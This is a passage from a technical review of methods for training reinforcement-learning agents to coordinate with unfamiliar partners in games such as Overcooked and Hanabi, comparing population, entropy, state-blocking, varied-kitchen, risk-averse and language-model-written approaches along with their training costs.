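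To measure how much of the cross-play failure comes from unfamiliar states, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents on each standard layout as follows:

1. Let every agent play with every other agent, without learning, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each agent in self-play, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. Repeat both steps until the agents have gone through them ten times.

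The agents trained for as many steps as ordinary self-play agents. Three layouts had a large gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with:

| Layout | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, saved states | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

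The gap understates the improvement on Coordination Ring because some agents there found a faster routine, which raised the average self-play score from 214 to 269. Their cross-play score of 198 is close to what ordinary agents score with their own copies. No pair failed completely on any of the three layouts.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from agents experiencing too few different states. However, the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so each agent had practised in situations that its test partners had helped to create. Testing the agents with partners from outside the group would show how much this mattered.

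The two explanations also overlap. When two cooks walk round a ring in opposite directions and block each other, their conventions conflict, and they are also in a state that neither has seen before. An agent that starts some training games from that state can learn to resolve the conflict by backing up. This works in Overcooked because both players can see the whole kitchen, so each can often tell from the current state what the other is trying to do.

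In an older study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) found that practice in more states doesn't always raise scores. They trained agents with models of people and started some training games from states that had come up when people played together. They then tested the agents in situations with one obviously right response. In some, the response is the same whoever the partner is, such as picking up a needed onion from a counter. In others, it depends on the partner. For example, the agent should take over the jobs of a partner that has stopped moving, but it can only notice that the partner has stopped by remembering the last few steps.

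Starting from human states improved the results on almost all types of test. But the average score with unfamiliar models of people stayed the same or fell, depending on which models the agents had trained with. This may be because models of people already lead an agent into states that its own copy would never produce, which leaves less to gain from varied starting states.

### What this means for MEP

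MEP's results in Overcooked fit both explanations. Its partners take different routes, which may teach the final agent other conventions. They also do odd things, like the cook that left an onion in a random spot, which gives the final agent practice in unusual states. The early snapshots in FCP may also help by providing this practice, since untrained partners have no useful convention to teach but leave the kitchen in many different states.

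The gains slightly favour the unfamiliar-states explanation. With the human proxy, the bonus helped most on Counter Circuit, a large kitchen with many possible states, and added almost nothing on Coordination Ring, where the direction of travel matters most. But practice from saved states greatly improved cross-play on both layouts, so this difference is weak evidence.

A direct test would be to save states from the final agent's games with MEP's training partners, then train a second agent only in self-play, starting from those states. If the second agent did as well with unfamiliar partners as MEP's final agent, the training partners would be useful mainly for the states they create. If it did worse, the final agent must also learn something from the training partners that it could not learn from the states alone.

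MEP doesn't always provide enough practice of either kind. In Teiletche and colleagues' tests, PopGen's agent changed jobs to suit its partner. It fetched about 10 dishes a game and hardly any onions when its partner filled and started the pot, but when its partner served, it put about 5 onions in the pot and fetched hardly any dishes. MEP's agent kept to fetching dishes and serving, and did little when its partner already had that job. It probably had too little practice in games where fetching onions was the only useful thing left to do, since no convention prevented it from fetching them.

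### Hidden recipes

Practice in more states is not enough when one player knows something that the other doesn't. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to create such situations. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, there are several recipes, and a display that only some positions can see shows which one to make. A wrong dish can cost 20 points, so scores can be negative. The new layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a larger version:

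- Grounded Coordination: one cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the food. The first cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that shows the recipe to both.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation: there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. They can use this to work out a code during the game.
- Demo Cook: there is neither a button nor feedback, so one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the other puts in the pot.

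Self-play agents avoid paying for the button by inventing a private code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger the code fails, and they stop working or keep delivering the wrong dish. Gessler and colleagues repeated their experiment with saved states on these layouts:

| Layout | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, saved states | Self-play, saved states |
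|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 156 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 165 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | 161 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | 137 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 170 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 192 |

The saved states include counters with various ingredients on them, but they can't show an agent what a new partner means by putting an ingredient there. The saved states helped most on the simple Demo Cook layout, possibly because the ingredients in a pot reveal the recipe no matter who put them there.

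Training with a population didn't solve the problem either. FCP's cross-play scores were positive on all six layouts, but the highest was 46. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and suggest that a larger one might help.

### Partners that avoid certain states

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* widens the range of states by changing the partners. Its method, SBC, penalises a partner for getting close to certain blocked states. A cook that must avoid one side of the kitchen has to find another route or leave some jobs to its teammate. If $\tilde{S}$ is the set of blocked states, the partner's reward is

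$$\tilde{R}_t = R_t - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s} \in \tilde{S}} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, not of an entropy bonus, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A single network plays all the partners, and the program specifies which states it should avoid in each game. The final agent receives only the ordinary reward, and it trains half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with a partner that is avoiding certain states. As training goes on, the program less often blocks states that the partners need for the task, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate.

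Unlike the entropy bonus, this penalty does not reward partners for acting at random. A partner does best by finding another good way to cook that avoids the blocked states.

The largest gain was in a game where four agents must go to four different goals. They can share out the goals in 24 ways, and an agent has to fit in with whichever way its partners use. Every method scored above 940 in self-play. In cross-play, SBC scored 957, compared with 236 for FCP, 128 for MEP and 77 for self-play. SBC also did well in Overcooked cross-play:

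| Layout | Self-play agents | FCP | MEP | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 64 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 168 |

The comparison is unfair to MEP, which had only 4 partners while FCP had 30. On Asymmetric Advantages, MEP's agents scored 40 even with copies of themselves, compared with 500 for ordinary self-play agents, so something probably went wrong in training. The researchers also tuned SBC's settings separately for each layout using cross-play scores, the same measure reported in the table. But tuning is unlikely to explain SBC's whole lead, because a simpler version that blocked states uniformly at random scored 257 on Coordination Ring and 119 on Counter Circuit, more than any rival method.

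SBC also makes its partners take some random actions. When the researchers kept the random actions but removed the partners that avoid states, the score on Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. This suggests that randomness alone prepares the final agent poorly for new partners there, which is evidence against the idea that the agent only needs to see more states. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of states from that of conventions, because blocking a state changes both where the partners go and how they divide the work.

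The researchers also had 40 people play one-minute games with seven methods on all five layouts. On every layout, people scored highest with SBC's agent, had the fewest collisions with it per delivery, and rated it highest for coordination. Games averaged 2.9 deliveries with SBC's agent, 2.1 with MEP's, and 1.4 with FCP's, so MEP did better than FCP with people even though it did worse in cross-play. Training took about two and a half hours for SBC and slightly longer for MEP with its four partners.

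### Varied kitchens

Changing the kitchen also produces new states, without requiring a partner population. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* introduced this approach, called CEC, with a game in which two players must go to different goal squares. If the positions never change, self-play agents settle on who goes up and who goes down, and fail with agents that settled on the opposite. CEC changes the starting positions and goals in every game. On an arrangement kept out of training, its agents scored 0.93 in cross-play, where a perfect partner would score about 0.96. FCP's agents scored lower, even though they had trained on that arrangement.

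For Overcooked, a generator keeps the walls of a standard kitchen and moves the pots, onions, plates and delivery points, which can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. CEC's agents had higher cross-play scores than FCP's on the five standard layouts, although only FCP's agents had trained there. Every method trained for 3 billion steps, so training length doesn't explain the difference. FCP's agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

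In a study with 80 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, CEC's agent scored significantly higher than FCP's and collided with people least often. E3T, which mixes random actions into a partner's policy, scored higher than CEC, but people found CEC's agent more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues found a task where varied environments alone are not enough. Two agents search a grid for food at two locations and earn a reward only when both stay at the same one. An agent could learn to always choose the upper location or to always choose the left one. Both rules work wherever the food is, so moving it puts little pressure on the agent to change its rule.

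CEC's agents coped well with new locations when they played with familiar partners, but their scores fell with unfamiliar ones. When both the locations and the partners were new, they got about half the score of CECP, which trains its final agent as follows:

1. Train several partners separately, each in self-play across many environments.
2. Freeze six of them at an early, a middle and a late stage, which makes 18 partners.
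3. Train the final agent in a randomly chosen environment with a randomly chosen partner.
4. Also train it to predict the next state from what has happened so far and its own next action.

Without the prediction task, CECP's cross-play scores clearly dropped. CEC has no such task, so varied partners may explain only part of CECP's advantage.

Some evidence suggests that agents learn things from varied partners that they don't learn from varied kitchens. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a partner's stage of training from the final agent's internal activity. It did better than chance with a CECP agent, and its accuracy increased during the game, but it failed with a CEC agent. The CECP agent also acts differently with skilled and unskilled partners. In one situation on Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, one pot needs one more onion, and a nearer pot needs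 two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, which saves time if the partner brings the last one. With an unskilled partner, it more often walks to the other pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

Combining varied partners with varied kitchens is difficult. Adding partners that acted at random half the time lowered CEC's average score on the standard layouts from 131 to 28. The CEC paper suggests that learning with such noisy partners in constantly changing kitchens may require larger networks and longer training.

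### Policies written by language models

Large language models can now produce agents that work with strangers even when the recipe is hidden. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, two hours to write a policy for each OvercookedV2 layout. The coding agents had no access to the internet or to the game's source code. The table compares their programs with MEP:

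| Layout | MEP, self-play | MEP, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra, cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 2 | 4 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 82 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 7 | 4 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 12 | 10 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 1 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 10 | 11 | 211 | 203 |

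On five of the six layouts, MEP's agents scored almost nothing even when paired with copies of themselves. They had apparently not learned to cook there, so these results provide little evidence about whether the bonus helps with conventions. The exception was the ring version of Grounded Coordination, where MEP scored 83 in cross-play, far above FCP's 6 and the −12 of ordinary self-play agents.

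The programs written by the language models signal their planned actions, monitor the partner's responses and change their approach if it doesn't work. This lets two programs establish a shared signalling code during the game. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its policy against, so it created a small population without being told to.

The instruction to write programs that suit unfamiliar partners mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater skill therefore doesn't prevent private conventions and may make them more effective. Less capable models also struggled with the harder task. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored only 8 and 4 in cross-play on the two Test-Time Protocol layouts.

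Programs written by the same model may work together partly because the model draws on the same knowledge each time. But programs written by different models also worked well together, and scored higher in cross-play than earlier methods. Their success probably didn't depend on the models remembering the benchmark either. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts. On two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves, its programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents.

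Chirra and colleagues didn't test the programs with people. The closest they came was testing them in Hanabi with bots trained on records of human games. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.3 out of 25 with these bots, about the same as the best earlier method they tested, which scored 19.7. A neural network trained with the help of a program scored higher, at 21.8. To train it, they gave GPT-6 Astra a written description of conventions that human players use, had it write a program that followed them, and then trained the network in self-play with an extra reward for choosing the same actions as the program.

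## Raising the entropy of a single agent

Agents from different self-play runs can learn to work together without a partner population if training makes each of them act much more randomly than usual. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave individual entropy a larger weight in ordinary self-play. After training, each agent always took its most likely action. In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 out of 25 and hardly changed the self-play score.

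A large entropy weight in self-play discourages agents from adopting arbitrary conventions, so separate runs tend to produce similar behavior. MEP uses entropy for almost the opposite purpose, to make partners differ.

### Two conventions and a safe action

Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions, once and at the same time. Both receive the payoff in the first player's row and the second player's column:

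$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Always choosing action 1 and always choosing action 2 are two conventions. Two agents score 2 if they follow the same convention and −2 if they follow different ones. Self-play is equally likely to find either convention, so the average cross-play score over many runs is 0. Action 3 scores 1 whatever the partner does.

Swapping the labels of actions 1 and 2 leaves every payoff unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry of the game. A policy is unchanged by the swap if it gives both actions the same probability. The best such policy always chooses action 3.

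Self-play alone doesn't find that policy. If both players choose action 1 slightly more often than action 2, action 1 becomes the better reply, and they choose it more often still. The entropy term resists this drift because it favours equal probabilities. Forkel and colleagues trained five pairs at each of six entropy weights and found that the drift stops at a weight between 1.0 and 1.2. The equations for this game give a threshold of about 1.10.

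At a weight of 1.2, each player chooses action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28% of the time. The pair averages only 0.69 because both players act so randomly. If each player instead always takes its most likely action, which Forkel and colleagues call greedification, both choose action 3 and the pair gets 1.

### The theorem

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite cooperative game has such a threshold. They consider agents that store a separate number $\theta(a \mid \tau)$ for each action $a$ after each history $\tau$ of what the agent has seen and done. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta(a \mid \tau)}$. Training moves $\theta$ in the direction

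$$F_\alpha(\theta) = \nabla J(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta) + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta} \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \, \nabla H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t)) \Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later steps. There is then a finite threshold $\alpha'$ such that, for every weight $\alpha > \alpha'$:

- exactly one set of numbers, $\theta^\alpha$, gives $F_\alpha(\theta^\alpha) = 0$, so training can come to rest only there;
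- the resulting policy respects every symmetry $\phi$ of the game, $\phi(\pi_{\theta^\alpha}) = \pi_{\theta^\alpha}$;
- training reaches $\theta^\alpha$ from any starting point.

All runs therefore end with the same policy, and cross-play equals self-play. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. If only entropy mattered, training would come to rest only at the uniformly random policy.
2. Adding a little task reward moves this resting point slightly but doesn't create a second one nearby.
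3. The rewards are bounded, so a large enough weight eventually brings $\theta$ into this neighbourhood from any starting point.
4. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry gives another resting point. Since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

In an earlier version of the paper, Forkel and colleagues also claimed that training with noisy estimates and steps of finite size would almost surely reach $\theta^\alpha$. They found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although they still believe it. The corrected theorem covers only exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps. It also doesn't cover neural networks, which share parameters between histories, so experiments are needed to find out whether the method works in a large game.

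The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good policy. With a very large entropy weight, every run converges to acting at random. Greedification can still recover a useful policy, because the most likely action at convergence is also the one with the highest expected reward. However, that expected reward assumes both players keep acting randomly.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained a network with memory, using four seeds for each setting and five in the five-player game. In cross-play, every player came from a different run. The higher weight was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players:

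| Players | Self-play, weight 0.01 | Cross-play, weight 0.01 | Self-play, higher weight | Cross-play, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four players, the higher weight raises the score with unfamiliar partners from near-total failure to almost perfect, while the self-play score drops by only a quarter of a point. The two-player result also beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a method designed specifically for playing with unfamiliar partners.

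The size of the two-player gain is uncertain. In another set of four runs with a weight of 0.01 and the same listed settings, cross-play was 22.78 instead of 15.45. The gain from raising the weight could therefore be 9 points or less than 2. The gains with three or more players are too large for a difference of this size to matter.

The threshold also depends on how training estimates the value of an action. PPO combines the rewards that followed the action with a second network's prediction of future reward. With the entropy weight at 0.05, two-player cross-play fell from 24.48 to 16.18 and then to 7.94 as Forkel and colleagues relied more on the prediction, while self-play stayed above 24.4. They suggest that errors in the prediction can favour one convention over another. When they relied on the rewards alone, both scores fell to 14.96. Anyone using this method therefore needs to tune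 both the entropy weight and the reliance on the prediction, and measure cross-play each time, because self-play can stay high when cross-play is low.

Two teams working independently would probably choose different entropy weights. Forkel and colleagues found that this difference does little harm in two-player Hanabi if both weights are high and close together. Agents whose networks had no memory needed much higher weights to become compatible.

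In Overcooked, cross-play between greedified agents sometimes kept improving up to an entropy weight of 0.50. The earlier Overcooked studies that Forkel and colleagues know of used at most 0.1 for this kind of training, and some used 0.005. Comparisons between MEP and self-play may therefore underestimate what self-play can do. The improvement may also come from broader experience, since agents that act more randomly see more of the kitchen during training, and practice in unfamiliar states greatly improves cross-play in that game.

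### Where a high weight fails

Forkel and colleagues use a communication game to show what can go wrong. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can send Bob one of two signals, "on" or "off", without losing points, or give up 3 points to show him the animal. Bob then guesses, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Either player can instead end the game, which gains the pair 1 point.

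Agents trained by self-play invent a code, such as "on" for a cat, and score 10. Two agents with opposite codes score −10 when paired. The best policy that respects the symmetry between the animals spends points to show the animal and scores 7. Greedified agents learned this policy at entropy weights from 8.1 to 8.5.

Suppose the deduction for showing the animal is 8 points instead of 3. Showing it is still the best policy without a code, since it leaves 2 points and ending the game gives 1. But at a weight of 8.3, Bob guesses right only about 70% of the time after seeing the animal. He guesses wrong 6% of the time and otherwise ends the game, so his turn is worth about 6.6 points on average. Alice would still expect 3.6 points from showing him the animal if the deduction were 3, but with a deduction of 8 she expects to lose 1.4, so she ends the game.

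Greedification would make Bob reliable, but it comes too late to help because Alice has already learned not to rely on him. With a penalty of 8 for showing the animal, doing so would be her best choice only if the entropy weight were about 4 or lower, and at those weights the players settle on a code instead.

The method also misses safe choices that look slightly worse during training. In another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, players who match on action 1 or 2 get 3 points, and players who match on action 3 get 2. A high weight makes actions 1 and 2 equally likely and action 3 less likely. Choosing between actions 1 and 2 at random then earns 1.5 points on average, while always choosing action 3 would earn 2. For the same reason, greedified agents would ignore the odd lever in the lever game and match strangers only one time in nine.

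The same difficulty may arise in Yokai, where Forkel and colleagues found that self-play and cross-play scores converged only at entropy weights so high that the agents no longer learned anything useful. A smaller increase in entropy can still help. In results that Chirra and colleagues compile for the nine-card game, high-entropy training raised cross-play from 1.6 to 4.1 and left self-play at 7.5. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, so a policy that works well with unfamiliar partners exists.

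Some tasks require the players to choose among equally good options during the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two players take seven turns pointing at five cards, then must privately pick the same one. Even if training removes any fixed preference for a colour or position, the players still have to agree on a card in each game. Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see where its partner is attending and train it to focus on the same objects. Their agents had the highest cross-play scores in this game, a foraging game and one OvercookedV2 layout.

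### How this differs from MEP

In the three-action game, MEP could lead the final agent to the same safe action for a different reason, which is that its partners disagree with each other. Suppose three of its five partners always choose action 1 and two always choose action 2. A final agent that chooses action 1 averages 0.4 with them, while one that chooses action 3, the safe action, earns 1.

This depends on how evenly the partners split. If four choose action 1 and one chooses action 2, action 1 averages 1.2. Uniform sampling then favours the majority's convention, as in the ring-shaped kitchen.

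The methods differ more when the same pair plays many rounds. MEP's final agent can then learn to copy its partner, as in the repeated lever game, and earn 2 in later rounds. An agent trained with a copy of itself that has no fixed convention gets little practice at following one. This matters when the partner is a person, because people often have conventions, but Forkel and colleagues tested only agreement between trained agents.

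Forkel and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to MEP, because MEP adds entropy to the reward. Training then credits an action for leading to situations where later choices are more random, as well as for its own randomness. In $F_\alpha$, the entropy term acts on each choice separately, so it gives no credit for reaching such situations.

Forkel and colleagues show why this matters by adding a second round to the three-action game. If the players score 2 in the first round, each chooses among ten actions that earn no reward. Two players who always choose action 1 have no entropy in the first round, but their combined entropy in the second can reach $2 \ln 10 \approx 4.6$. Players who choose at random in both rounds reach the second round only two times in nine, so their total entropy averages about 3.2.

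Adding entropy to the reward therefore gives the players a reason to adopt a convention, and a larger weight on entropy strengthens that reason. Both conventions offer the same benefit, so separate runs can still end up with different ones however large the weight is.

This counterexample doesn't show that MEP fails. MEP's partners are supposed to differ, so a guarantee that they would all learn the same policy would defeat the purpose of the population. The example also concerns the entropy of a single pair rather than that of a population's average policy. In addition, Zhao and colleagues use entropy weights small enough that the task reward usually dominates.

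An entropy reward can favour a convention merely because the convention leads to many pointless choices. In a kitchen, the reward could similarly favour routines with long waits.

The theorem wouldn't apply either if MEP's entropy term were taken out of the reward and used as in $F_\alpha$. The proof requires an entropy term with a single maximum. Individual entropy has one, but population entropy has many maxima, because random partners can reach the same value as partners with different fixed habits. Even a very large weight on population entropy therefore wouldn't select one policy.

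### Entropy and changed environments

A single agent's entropy may also make it more robust when the environment changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a guarantee of this kind for training that includes entropy in the objective. Here $r$ is the reward at each step, $T$ the number of steps and $J_{\text{ent}}$ the total reward plus entropy. The guarantee is

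$$\text{worst-case total reward} \;\ge\; T \exp\big( J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; \bar r) \big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T} \log r + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The worst case covers a set of environments similar to the training environment, and the set grows with the policy's entropy. The agent must train on the modified reward $\bar r$, which includes the randomness of the next state. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that $\bar r$ can be hard to estimate.

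From one agent's point of view, its partner is part of the environment, but two of the theorem's conditions limit how far it applies to new partners. It requires a positive reward at every step, and Overcooked gives no reward on most steps. It also excludes any environment in which something that could happen in training has become impossible, so it tends not to cover a new partner that replaces one convention with another. For example, if the training partner sometimes walked clockwise, the guarantee doesn't cover a new partner that never does.

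Their experiments show how entropy can help. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in its way. The arm trained without the entropy term always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the arm trained with it used many routes, some of which still worked. When they instead moved the puck during a trial, only the arm trained with the largest entropy weight could handle big displacements.

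The arm benefits from still acting randomly after training. Greedification removes that randomness, so this explanation doesn't apply directly to Forkel and colleagues' agents. It doesn't apply to MEP's final agent either, since only its training partners receive the population bonus.

### Preparing for a partner's mistakes

Another way to avoid a population is to train an agent against harmful but plausible changes in its partner's behaviour. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, replace the agent's usual score with partner $\pi_B$ by

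$$\min_q \Big[ J(\pi_A, q) + \frac{1}{\tau} D_{KL}(q, \pi_B) \Big].$$

Here $q$ is an adversary that takes the partner's place. It tries to lower the score but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. $\tau$ sets how cautious the agent is. When $\tau$ is near zero, the adversary copies the partner, and when $\tau$ is very large, it can do almost anything the partner might do.

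In the three-action game, suppose the partner chooses action 1 in 99% of games and action 2 in the rest. Action 1 then earns 1.96 on average. With $\tau = 2$, its value under the formula is 0.29, because the adversary can make the rare mistake much more common. Action 3 is still worth 1, so a cautious agent prefers it. But if the partner never chose action 2, the adversary couldn't either, and the agent would keep to the convention. Qu and colleagues therefore also include an ordinary entropy term, which keeps every action possible.

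The paper's main concern is free-riding, where one agent leaves the work to the other. It introduces a small kitchen in which both agents share the points for handling onions, but each loses points for its own movements. In all 30 runs of ordinary self-play, one agent avoided moving and let its partner do the work. Two such agents from different runs achieved little when paired. The agent trained with FCP also learned to free-ride, because its self-play partners behaved too much alike.

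When agents were trained with the adversary, both contributed, and they scored higher in cross-play. Qu and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple two-player games, enough caution rules out any given degree of free-riding. An idle agent depends entirely on its partner, so an adversary that stops working hurts it badly.

Tuning the entropy weight alone didn't produce reliable cooperation with new partners in Qu and colleagues' kitchen or in a game where two agents chase a third. This doesn't contradict Forkel and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the players share every reward and penalty. Unlike the standard Overcooked kitchens, Qu and colleagues' kitchen doesn't meet that assumption.

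They also trained language models to solve maths problems in pairs, with each model seeing the other's answer and revising its own. In all six pairings of separately trained models of different sizes, training with the adversary raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%, and the other five were between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Each model had only one training run per method, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

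## What the method costs

MEP requires training a population before the final agent. Zhao and colleagues trained five partners for 11 million steps each, or 55 million in all, while a single self-play agent would need about 11 million. Most of the extra training comes from using a population, and FCP requires it too. The bonus adds little computation, but searching for a good entropy weight can take more steps than everything else.

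### Steps and hours

If $K$ partners train for $T_{\text{partner}}$ steps each and the final agent trains for $T_{\text{final}}$ steps, the total is

$$K \, T_{\text{partner}} + T_{\text{final}}.$$

Training the final agent can account for a large part of the total training. For ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues trained a self-play agent for 10 million steps and used 50, 80 and 100 million steps for populations of 12, 24 and 36 partners. These larger figures seem to cover only the final agent, because 50 million steps shared among 12 partners would give each less than half of what the self-play agent got. Training 12 partners separately for 10 million steps each would add 120 million. If the 12 were instead four partners, each saved at three stages of training, they would add only 40 million, because saving a stage takes no extra training.

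Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, measured training time on Cramped Room. They also report the average score with the human proxy over the five standard layouts:

| Method | Training hours | Score with the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Population-based training | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| FCP | 7.6 | 71.7 |
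| MEP | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T, their own method | 1.9 | 114.1 |

MEP took 36 times as long as self-play and more than twice as long as FCP. Yan and colleagues don't give the population sizes they used, so the bonus may not explain the gap between MEP and FCP.

Training time also depends on the program and the number of steps. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, self-play took an average of 1 hour 33 minutes for 30 million steps, and E3T took only seven minutes longer.

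A finished population can train any number of final agents, so each additional agent adds only $T_{\text{final}}$ to the total. But the partners have learned to play only in the kitchen layout they trained on, so five layouts need five populations, or 275 million steps at Zhao and colleagues' settings.

### The bonus itself

The program computes the bonus by running every partner's network on each state it records. This adds four evaluations per action with five partners and nine with ten. A larger population also plays more games, so the total rises from 220 million extra evaluations for five partners to 990 million for ten. For a small population, this should add only modestly to training time, because running a network takes much less computation than updating it.

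Avoiding pairwise divergences, whose number grows quadratically with the population, saves very little computation at this scale. Comparing five partners in pairs adds 120 terms, whereas computing one 64-unit layer from another in a single partner's network takes 4,096 multiplications. Pairwise comparisons would add significant computation only with hundreds of partners.

A more practical drawback is that MEP's partners can't train independently. Training each one requires the current networks of the others, and in Zhao and colleagues' program they take turns. By contrast, ten computers can train ten FCP partners at once, although Qu and colleagues point out that every run must finish before the final agent can start training.

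### How many partners to train

Zhao and colleagues argue that the bonus saves computation because MEP did better with five partners than FCP did with ten. If each partner takes the same number of training steps, that would cut the population's training from 110 million steps to 55 million. But prioritised sampling may explain part of that result. Yu and colleagues tested the bonus without prioritised sampling and found that it could replace extra partners on Counter Circuit but made almost no difference on Coordination Ring, so the saving probably depends on the kitchen.

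More partners don't always help. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, trained MEP with different numbers of partners for five-player Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. They tested the final agents with agents from other runs of MEP and with 40 agents from ordinary self-play methods:

| Partners | Score with other MEP runs | Score with self-play agents |
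|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

Hui and colleagues trained all their models for the same length of time, so a final agent with 15 partners got about half as much practice with each partner as an agent with eight. Longer training might prevent the drop, but it would take more compute. Training a population may also be a poor use of compute for this game, since Forkel and colleagues reached 21.3 in cross-play by raising the entropy weight in ordinary self-play.

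Another option is to get more partners out of an existing population. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* introduces GAMMA, which trains a model on the partners' games and then generates new partners that fall between the existing ones. Final agents trained this way did better with people than agents trained on the original population alone. But GAMMA adds to the training time. In the state-blocking study, it took roughly six and a half hours, about 2.7 times as long as that study's own method, partly because it needed 100 million steps to perform reasonably.

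### Tuning the weight

Zhao and colleagues tried eight entropy weights on each layout. Training just one population per weight takes 440 million steps per layout, or 2.2 billion for all five, before any final agent starts training. By comparison, CEC trains one agent for all five layouts and many other kitchens in 3 billion steps, which took 44 hours in the state-blocking study.

Published weights save little of this work, because they don't carry over well between programs. Zhao and colleagues used 0.04 on Forced Coordination and 0.01 on Counter Circuit, while Loo and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.005 on the same layouts. Yan and colleagues also found MEP hard to tune in a 100-by-100 version of the row-and-column game. With two partners and a weight of 15, the agents earned the full score with their own partners but missed the one column that suits unfamiliar partners. Yan and colleagues settled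 on a weight of 5.

Testing only zero and two other weights would still take 165 million steps per layout, three times as many as training just the population that someone would finally use.

### Skill and variety

The bonus can make partners cook less well, as it did on Forced Coordination, but training with a somewhat less skilled partner can still improve the final agent. Yan and colleagues show this with E3T, whose training partner takes a random action a fixed share of the time. On Coordination Ring, the final agent's scores rose and then fell as that share increased from 10% to 90%. Scores peaked at 50% with the human proxy and 30% with other trained agents. Yan and colleagues suggest that the proxy often stands still, which reduces the need for close coordination.

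Beyond a certain point, a higher weight doesn't make the training partners more varied. Hui and colleagues tested a diversity term of their own at three weights. At 0, the partners soon chose the same action in almost every situation, and the final agent did badly with unfamiliar partners. A weight of 1 kept the training partners different. At 10, they were no more varied than at 1, but they played worse with copies of themselves.

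### Random actions instead of a population

E3T needs no population. The final agent $\pi_A$ trains with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random:

$$\pi_{\text{partner}} = (1 - \varepsilon) \, \pi_A + \varepsilon \, \pi_{\text{random}}.$$

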